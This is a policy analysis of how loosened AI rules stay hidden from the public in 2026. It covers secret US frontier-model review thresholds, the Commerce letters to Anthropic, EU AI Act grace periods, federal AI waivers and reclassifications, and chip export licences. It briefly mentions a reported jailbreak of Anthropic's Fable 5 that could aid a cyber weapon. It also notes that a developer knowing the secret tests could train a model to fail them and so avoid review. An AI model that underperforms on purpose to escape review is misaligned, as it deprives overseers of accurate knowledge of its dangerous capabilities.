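Developers who know that a threshold has been relaxed seem to have little reason to complain, but the change can harm developers who don't know about it. Suppose an agency tells one company that it may train up to 10^27 FLOP, while its rival keeps to the published limit of 10^26 and loses customers as a result. The rival is a regulated party with a strong reason to complain, but it doesn't know that the limit was relaxed for the other company.

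The rival might be able to use section 552, because the statute protects people from being "adversely affected by" an unpublished rule, which on its face is wider than being penalized under one. But it's unclear what the rival would gain. If a court declared the secret rule ineffective against the rival, the other company would still have its larger model, and the agency would still be free not to act. The rival needs an order setting the relaxation aside, and it would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit against the agency to get one.

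A secret relaxation might also come out through the company that benefited. If a new administration tried to penalize that company for exceeding the published limit, the company would want to produce its permission in court. This possibility deters officials somewhat, although disclosure might take years.

### Who else could sue

To have standing to sue a federal agency, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the agency's conduct caused and that a court could remedy (Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife, 1992).

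Competitors have the best record of challenging relaxed rules. In 1982 the regulator of US credit unions began to let them recruit members from several unrelated employers, although the statute limited membership to groups with a "common bond". Banks sued in 1990. In 1998 the Supreme Court held, in National Credit Union Administration v. First National Bank & Trust, that the banks could sue and that the regulator had misread the statute. The case is a close parallel to the AI case because the regulator relaxed the limit by reinterpreting the statute, without any change to its text. But the banks knew about the new policy and wanted to end it. An AI developer that discovered a rival's secret permission might prefer to request the same permission rather than challenge it.

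People who are denied information can sometimes sue too. In Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998), voters challenged a decision that the lobbying group AIPAC was not a "political committee" and so did not have to disclose its donors. The Supreme Court let them sue because they had been denied information that, on their reading, the statute entitled them to. If a federal law required developers above a threshold to publish safety reports, and an agency quietly reclassified a model as falling below it, readers of those reports could make a similar argument. They would probably need to show that going without the report had some real consequence, because the Court has been stricter about such injuries since 2021.

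A citizen who fears that the relaxation makes a catastrophe more likely would struggle to establish standing to sue, because courts usually treat a risk that everyone shares as a matter for elections. Under Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), losing the chance to comment on a rule isn't enough either, unless the change also threatens a concrete interest of the plaintiff. Freedom-of-information requesters can establish standing much more easily, but they can win only documents.

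Even a plaintiff who can show an injury faces another obstacle if the government relaxed the threshold by not enforcing it. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. It left open whether they can review a general policy so extreme that the agency is abandoning its statutory duties. If the published limit were 10^26 FLOP, a policy of ignoring every model below 10^27 might come close. State governments are unlikely to do much better than other plaintiffs. In United States v. Texas (2023), the Court held that two states lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines that narrowed whom immigration officers should arrest, although the states said the policy cost them money.

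Governments can sue more easily under EU law. A member state, the Parliament or the Council can ask the EU's courts to annul a binding Commission decision without showing that the decision harmed it, so France could in principle challenge a decision that released a provider from the systemic-risk duties. It would have two months to do so, counted from the day it learned of the decision if the Commission had not published it. A rival company or a campaign group would normally have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which few outsiders manage to do. A resident of the EU could complain about the missing list of models to the European Ombudsman, who can recommend publication but can't order it.

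### Guidance, enforcement priorities and grace periods

All these duties attach most firmly to formal rules. Much of what determines a threshold's practical effect is less formal.

The European Commission published its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, but they aren't binding, and it can revise them without giving Parliament or the Council three months to object. They can still affect which models the AI Act covers. Their indicative test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, does not obviously fit that description. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it falls into a "blind spot", even though such models could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper attributes this to the guidelines'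 narrow interpretation and to ambiguities in the Act itself, so better guidance might not be enough to bring ESM3 under the Act.

Enforcement priorities are harder to see. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another concerned safety and security, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). A commissioner reportedly confirmed only that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. There are good reasons not to name companies this early, but outsiders had no list of the models the Commission treats as carrying systemic risk, and the names would have given them some indication of which models those were.

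The best-documented AI example is the AI Act's grace period, which gives models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply. In its published answers to companies' questions, the European Commission says it treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model. It concedes that the grace period may therefore cover a release "happening now".

Suppose a developer pre-trained a model in 2024, put it on sale in spring 2025, greatly improved it with reinforcement learning and released the result under a new name in December 2026. Under the Commission's interpretation, this is still the 2025 model, so the developer's duties begin in August 2027. A competitor that releases an equally capable model the same week, from a fresh pre-training run, must comply immediately. To outsiders, it would wrongly seem that the first developer was breaking the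 law or that the Commission was ignoring it.

The Commission reasons, fairly, that developers change their models constantly and that nobody has found a good line between an update and a new model. It published its interpretation, so the relaxation is public, but outsiders have no way to see where it applies. The Commission acknowledges that determining this may require non-public details of how a model was trained.

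AIAL ran into this problem in August. It counted 20 models that lacked the required summary of their training data, excluding those it thought had until 2027 to publish one. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might have been enough if Sol was built on Luna, but otherwise OpenAI had to publish a second. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol was built on Luna, and decided to treat such models as separate in future.

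## The unpublished US framework for frontier models

Since the summer of 2026, the US government has reviewed some frontier models before their release, using a threshold it has never published. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the government nor the developers have to report what happens. This is the hardest case for detection because outsiders have no earlier threshold to compare with the present one. They have had to rely on service outages, company statements, leaks and a lawsuit.

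### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the review on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides on the threshold after consulting other officials.

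The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

Outsiders could see how much the review period shrank before Trump signed the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a May draft and found that the maximum had fallen from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

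Nobody outside the process can make that comparison for the threshold. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. Because the threshold is classified, the public can't tell how narrow the criteria are.

Because the review is voluntary, a developer can skip it without violating anything. The appearance of a powerful model without a review is therefore not clear evidence that the framework has been relaxed.

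### The letters to Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also act without the framework. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The suspension included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

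The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

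Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter. Its published export regulations normally name the products, uses and buyers that require a licence. But they also let Commerce inform a single company, in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The requirement takes effect at once, without notice and comment, and Commerce needn't publish the letter in the Federal Register.

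According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, and it does not publish them. Broader, published restrictions often follow. Commerce can also relax the requirement by sending the same company another letter, which it need not publish either.

Lawyers had to guess at the legal basis of the Anthropic order until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then pointed out that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet had restricted access for every foreign national. It also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model's code or its weights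 (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

On 26 June Commerce eased the restriction in another letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says the public learned of this from the news site Semafor that evening. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) notes that Commerce lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to guardrails. The models returned on 1 July, after nineteen days.

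### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

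In its account, OpenAI mentions a request but no legal order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that collected these statements, argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic, and that the programme is voluntary in name only. If that is right, the government can impose or relax a deployment condition through a request alone. An outsider looking for a changed rule would have no document to examine unless somebody disclosed the correspondence.

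### A framework kept from the public

On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House briefed a few companies on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

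Observers were surprised that the framework wasn't published, because the executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Some of the contents leaked within a day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework had no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk, and that various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the reviews. This gives the government wide discretion to change the limit by judging cases differently.

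The framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported this, citing three people who spoke anonymously about private conversations. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) added that the text does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. The exclusion has a practical basis, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But it removes a whole category of models from the review, and the public would not have known about it if those three people had not spoken to reporters.

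Even the companies involved may not have a reliable record of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they had seen a draft and sent back edits but were by then essentially relying on memory. If an official told a developer in December that the framework had always allowed a certain kind of release, the developer might be unable to check. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

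### What disclosure requests produced

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part in the government's reviews and what legal authority the government had for them. On 1 September it sued four parts of the government to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

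By mid-September, the White House science office had released the first result, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they contained little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of documents and reached an agreement with the government. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records the government had found, 60 pages in total.

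The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which the government describes each withheld record and gives its legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the entries:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- The only record on legal authority is a draft executive order dated 24 May, which is also seven pages long.
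- The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce letter, dated 25 June to 17 September, that told AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

This index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. It shows that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework, and that they sent a clearance message every three days on average. It does not show how many partners each message covered, or whether approval became easier over time, but it does provide a rough baseline. If a later index listed 100 messages for a similar period, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the government was reviewing more models or had relaxed its criteria for partners.

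The government withheld the framework on three grounds, including a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. Its use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, although the official may have been speaking loosely, and the government's rules allow it to classify a document even after somebody has requested it.

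The third is Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and privileged communications. The government's position looks weaker here. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court held that this exemption does not protect the "working law" an agency has adopted. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, despite the government's claim of presidential privilege. But Protect Democracy could win on Exemption 5 and still not get the framework, because any one exemption is enough to withhold it and courts usually defer to the government on classification.

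By early December, no court ruling on these exemptions and no further records had become public. Congress may be able to obtain more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and have promised subpoenas on technology policy. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't apply to Congress, though the president could still claim executive privilege. A House chair set a precedent for a committee publishing Commerce records in November by releasing licensing data on chip sales to China.

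### Why a loosening is harder to see than a tightening

The events of the summer came to light in quite different ways.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Direction | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter | Both models went offline and Anthropic explained why, the same day |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Tighter | OpenAI's launch statement |
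| 26 June | Let listed partners use Mythos 5 | Looser | A press report about the letter, the same day |
| 1 July | Ended the controls on Anthropic's models | Looser | The models came back |
| 8 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Looser | A press report |
| By early August | Left open-weight models out of the framework | Looser | Anonymous sources |
| 25 June to 17 September | Cleared partners for early access | Looser | The index of 30 October, without the partners' names |

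A tightening usually becomes known because somebody loses access. Anthropic's customers noticed within hours, and the company had a strong reason to tell them that the government was responsible. Three of the loosenings also became known quickly, but they eased restrictions that were already public, so customers and reporters were waiting for news. Nobody was waiting for news of most partner clearances, and the earliest took four months to become public.

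Loosening a threshold can leave even less trace if it happens before a restriction takes effect. Suppose a model is covered when it solves 60% of the NSA's classified test problems, and the NSA raises this figure to 80%. A model that solves 70% would have gone to review, but its developer can now launch it directly. Outsiders see an ordinary launch, as they would if the model had solved only 50%, if its developer had declined to take part, or if officials had reviewed it and raised no objection.

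The developer might clarify this, but it doesn't have to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither companies nor the government is required to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". If he hadn't, outsiders would have had no official record of the review to consult.

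The length of a review is just as hard to observe. The 30-day review takes place before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, when few outsiders know the model exists. If officials cut the review to ten days, the only visible effect would be an earlier launch, and outsiders rarely know the originally planned launch date.

The government can hide a tightening too. If officials persuaded a developer to hold back an unannounced model, no customer would lose anything. The limits on GPT-5.6 became public because OpenAI chose to explain them. So the asymmetry is only a tendency, and it depends on whether someone who knows about the change has a reason to talk about it.

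A restricted company has a reason to point out leniency towards its rivals. Anthropic did so in June when it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shared the weaknesses in question. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. An outsider could reasonably ask whether the government was holding Anthropic to a stricter limit than other companies. But Anthropic was not a neutral source, and it could compare its models only with those its rivals had released.

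Changes of staff could also move the limit. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had put the order into effect, with Kirsten Davies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. There is no evidence that this changed how the government applies the framework. But if Davies judged cases more leniently than Cairncross had, the limit could loosen without any change to the seven-page text.

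### The halt to public model assessments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tested models and published assessments of what they could do, which gave outsiders a partial substitute for the secret test results. In June, days after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing while they implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Officials also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

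These assessments, which are no longer available, could have helped outsiders estimate the threshold. If CAISI had published cyber scores for ten models, and outsiders had learned from company statements which ones went through review, they could have seen roughly what score triggered it. They could then have noticed if a later model with a higher score was not reviewed. The method would have been rough, because CAISI's tests may differ from the NSA's, but it would have used two independent sources.

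The halt has outlasted the 60 days in which agencies had to design the framework. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre, now called CAISSI, still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

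### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Officials have said little in public about why they are withholding the framework, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. In the October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also said it had derived the list of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists.

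There is a strong security argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact problems could train a model to fail them to avoid review. A foreign government could learn which kinds of attack the NSA knows how to look for. There is also a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names, since a list of the banks and utilities with early access would help attackers work out which ones lack it.

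The case for keeping the framework's general terms secret is much weaker. The executive order gives the length of the review, and officials have explained the rest to several companies. The exclusion of open-weight models has been public since August, with no reported harm to security.

Critics of the secrecy come from several political camps. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's approach. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it. Smaller AI developers also object because their larger rivals know the rules and they don't.

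The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, arguing that the present system would let the administration secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one when they see neither the criteria nor the list. The administration's record adds to the distrust. In August a federal judge found its actions against Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Pentagon "illegal and baseless", FedScoop reported.

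De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models, but she wants the criteria for coverage to be public, along with the existence, duration and outcome of each review. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would announce any restriction promptly, with a reason, and keep a public log of waivers and extensions. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

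Such figures would help outsiders notice a loosening even if the threshold stayed secret. Suppose developers asked about 20 models in one year, and officials found that 12 were covered, reviewed them for a median of 26 days and restricted three. The next year, developers asked about 40 models, and officials found that only six were covered, reviewed them for a median of eight days and restricted none. The share of models covered would have fallen from 60% to 15%. There could be an innocent explanation, such as developers asking about many smaller models to be safe, but Congress and the press would know to ask why the share fell. De Mooy's list doesn't include the number of models developers ask about, which is needed to calculate that share.

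The government could also prove that the secret framework had changed, without revealing its contents, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. Officials would need to add some random text to the file first, so that outsiders couldn't guess the wording and check their guess against the code. A new code would show that somebody had edited the document, but not whether they had corrected a typo or exempted many companies. If a court or a congressional committee later obtained the file, it could confirm that this was the version in force on a given date.

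## Waivers, exemptions and licences

Waivers, exemptions and individual licences are all variances, which excuse one party from a rule that still binds others. Regulators need them because no rule fits every case, but if they grant enough of them, the rule binds almost nobody. Suppose a law requires outside testing of every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and 20 models qualify. If the regulator privately excuses 17 of them, only three need testing, but comparing this year's text of the law with last year's would not reveal the change.

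The number of variances means little by itself. A single waiver for the most widely used model could matter more than 17 for obscure ones, and a one-year waiver that officials renew every year is effectively permanent. Outsiders need to know who received each variance, what it excuses them from, when it ends, and how many cases the rule covers in total. They rarely get this information for AI. For example, the public learned from a news report of the June letter that let listed partners use Anthropic's Mythos 5.

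### What good practice looks like

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted nine recommendations on waivers and exemptions in December 2017. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly let an agency excuse someone from a requirement and "exemption" where that power is only implied, but gives the same advice for both.

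Agencies should set and publish standards and procedures for granting variances, and consider asking for comments before adopting them. They should treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances. When they grant a variance, they should announce how long it lasts, even if it is indefinite. They should also consider taking public comments on individual requests, and should explain each decision in writing, publishing the explanation where privacy and other legal or policy concerns allow.

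ACUS also advises an agency that has approved many similar variances to consider changing the rule itself. This would help outsiders a good deal, because one public amendment, usually with notice and comment, would replace many private permissions.

However, the recommendations aren't binding, and most are hedged with phrases such as "should consider" and "to the extent practicable". They also cover only permission given in advance. If an agency lets a company break a rule and then decides not to penalize it, ACUS has no advice on what to publish.

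### The federal waiver system for AI

The most complete public system for AI variances in the United States covers the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set it up in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI by 3 April 2026 or safely stop using it. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

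AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and government services. An agency that wants to skip a safeguard for such a use needs a waiver, and the memo attaches seven conditions:

1. **Written determination.** The agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must rest on a risk assessment of the particular system in its context, so one waiver can't cover every chatbot the agency owns.
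2. **No delegation.** The chief AI officer must make the decision personally.
3. **Central tracking.** The officer keeps track of all the agency's waivers in one place and reassesses a waiver if the conditions of use change significantly.
4. **Report to OMB.** The officer has 30 days after granting or revoking a waiver to report its scope, the justification and the supporting evidence.
5. **Yearly recertification.** The officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid.
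6. **Public summary.** The agency must publish a description of each waiver and the reason for it, as far as law and government policy allow.
7. **Nil return.** An agency with nothing in force must state that publicly.

Without a nil return, outsiders can't distinguish an agency that has granted no waivers from one that hasn't published them. If an agency publishes a nil return and an undisclosed waiver later comes to light, the agency has made a false statement, which is harder to excuse than an omission.

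OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies that withhold AI uses from the public to publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many safeguards they have waived for each. Agencies may not withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment or to hide a violation of the law.

The weakest part of the system is probably that the chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI adoption, can grant waivers without OMB's approval. OMB only receives a report of each one. The memo sets no maximum duration, so a waiver can last as long as the officer keeps certifying it. The waiver rules don't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

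### What agencies reported after the deadline

Few signs of waivers appeared before the deadline. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four agencies' compliance plans and found that the Department of Labor and a small justice agency expected to grant none. It listed existing waivers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration as "undisclosed".

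After the deadline, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes just one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

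Most agencies didn't mention waivers in their inventories, the public lists of AI uses that each agency must publish. A few listed a waiver as a possible answer but never selected it. Neither group made a nil return, which is an explicit statement that no waiver is in force.

Several agencies moved uses out of reach of the safeguards in other ways:

- The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact.
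- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" back to "pre-deployment" or into retirement. It filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

Some of these changes were probably right. A general office assistant like Copilot seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, and retiring a tool that lacks safeguards follows the memo. But a reader who looked only for waivers would have missed all of these changes.

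The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor responded to FedScoop. Homeland Security posted its update in July, but Justice had still not posted one when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in its January inventory. The FBI had disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses in January and had completed none of the required safeguards for them.

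An agency that omits a required safeguard without a waiver is in breach, unless OMB has privately agreed to overlook the omission. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use, for example, still hadn't met all the requirements after the deadline, and FedScoop mentions no waiver for it. Such gaps seem to be common. Treasury auditors examined five high-impact uses at the IRS and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The near absence of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies were applying the safeguards, since they may have had little reason to request waivers if nobody was going to enforce the requirements.

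### Why a count of waivers misses reclassification

Under M-25-21, an agency can avoid the safeguards without a waiver by deciding that a use isn't high-impact or by calling it a pilot. Both are easier than getting a waiver.

| | Waiver | Finding that a use is not high-impact | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, personally | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | The chief AI officer certifies it |
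| Main test | The safeguard adds risk or blocks critical work | The AI's output isn't a principal basis for an important decision | Limited scale and duration |
| What OMB receives | A report within 30 days | The written finding, if OMB asks for it | No separate report |
| Renewal | Every year | None required | None, though the pilot should be short |

Agencies must make the written finding in the middle column only for uses on the memo's list of those presumed to be high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud or screening job applicants. Under the memo, agencies are to publish these findings along with their waivers, but the section of OMB's reporting instructions that sets a deadline for public summaries covers only waivers. In the inventory, OMB asks whether each use is high-impact, and asks about safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. An agency that relabels a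 use as not high-impact can therefore leave the safeguard fields blank.

Agencies have used this route much more than waivers. Their 2025 inventories listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four uses they labelled high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

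FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared DHS's July update with the January version. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the tool's safeguard information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also erased the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". DHS did explain why it had downgraded a visa database, and it moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

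Finding these changes requires matching individual entries, because totals can move in the opposite direction. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the number of uses in the riskiest category rose from 351 in 2024 to 445 in 2025, which looks like tighter control. But among the more than 1,000 uses it matched across the two years by agency and name, 32 lost that status, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement, while 175 kept it and only eight gained it.

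The category had also changed between the two inventories. Brookings describes the old test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so some of the 32 may have dropped out because the definition narrowed. Langevin notes that the 2024 policy already used the words "principal basis" in its main definition, which suggests the new wording explains less of the change. An outsider would need each agency's reasons to tell whether the cause was the narrower definition or a more lenient reading of it.

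Matching entries across updates is harder than it should be because OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use but lets agencies delete that column from the public version. A comparison by name could miss a downgrade if the agency renames the tool in the same update.

The most useful report would be a reconciliation, like a bank statement with an opening balance, every movement and a closing balance. Suppose an agency starts the year with 40 deployed high-impact uses and ends with 31. It reports no waivers. Its reconciliation reads:

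40 + 3 newly deployed − 6 found not high-impact − 2 moved back to pilot − 3 retired − 1 deleted = 31.

Readers would immediately know to ask about the six, the two and the one. The agency should give the permanent identifier, date and reason for each movement, and keep the old safeguard entries visible.

A reconciliation can't catch a use that the agency never listed. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". Federal contract records gave outsiders one possible clue, a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention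 Pilot and Bootcamp", which may be the same project. Comparing inventories with contracts is an easy way to look for omissions.

An interpretation can also relax the rules for many uses at once. In August 2026, Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told agencies that OPM considers common uses of AI in hiring generally not high-impact (Kupor 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). This includes software that screens or ranks applicants, provided an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on that record. OMB's text didn't change, but the relaxation isn't secret, because Kupor published his interpretation.

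Kupor's conditions are fairly strict as written. If officials merely approve what the AI suggests, the use counts as high-impact. But outsiders can't see how carefully officials review applications. An official who reviewed 400 job applicants in two hours would spend an average of 18 seconds on each, which is hardly independent review, but only someone with the agency's internal records could calculate that.

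### AI chip export licences

The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips partly to limit how much computing power China can use to train models. An export licence is an exception to that control, and the public normally can't see who gets one.

This secrecy comes from statute. The older export law required Commerce to withhold information about licence applications unless the secretary decided that release was in the national interest, as the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) describes. In that case, the court let Commerce refuse a research group's request for licensing records. The current law has a similar rule, which is reasonable because an application can reveal a company's customers, prices and plans to its competitors.

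Changes to the general policy are much easier to follow. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, changed how the bureau reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. This was clearly a relaxation, but its size was unclear because "case by case" could mean approving 5% of applications or 95%. Financial News (2026) reported in July that the government had been issuing such licences since early in the year and had refused some applicants.

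U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires Commerce to report on export licensing every year to one House committee and one Senate committee. For each licence application it covers, the report must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the date of submission. Commerce must also report the results of its checks on how buyers use the goods. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

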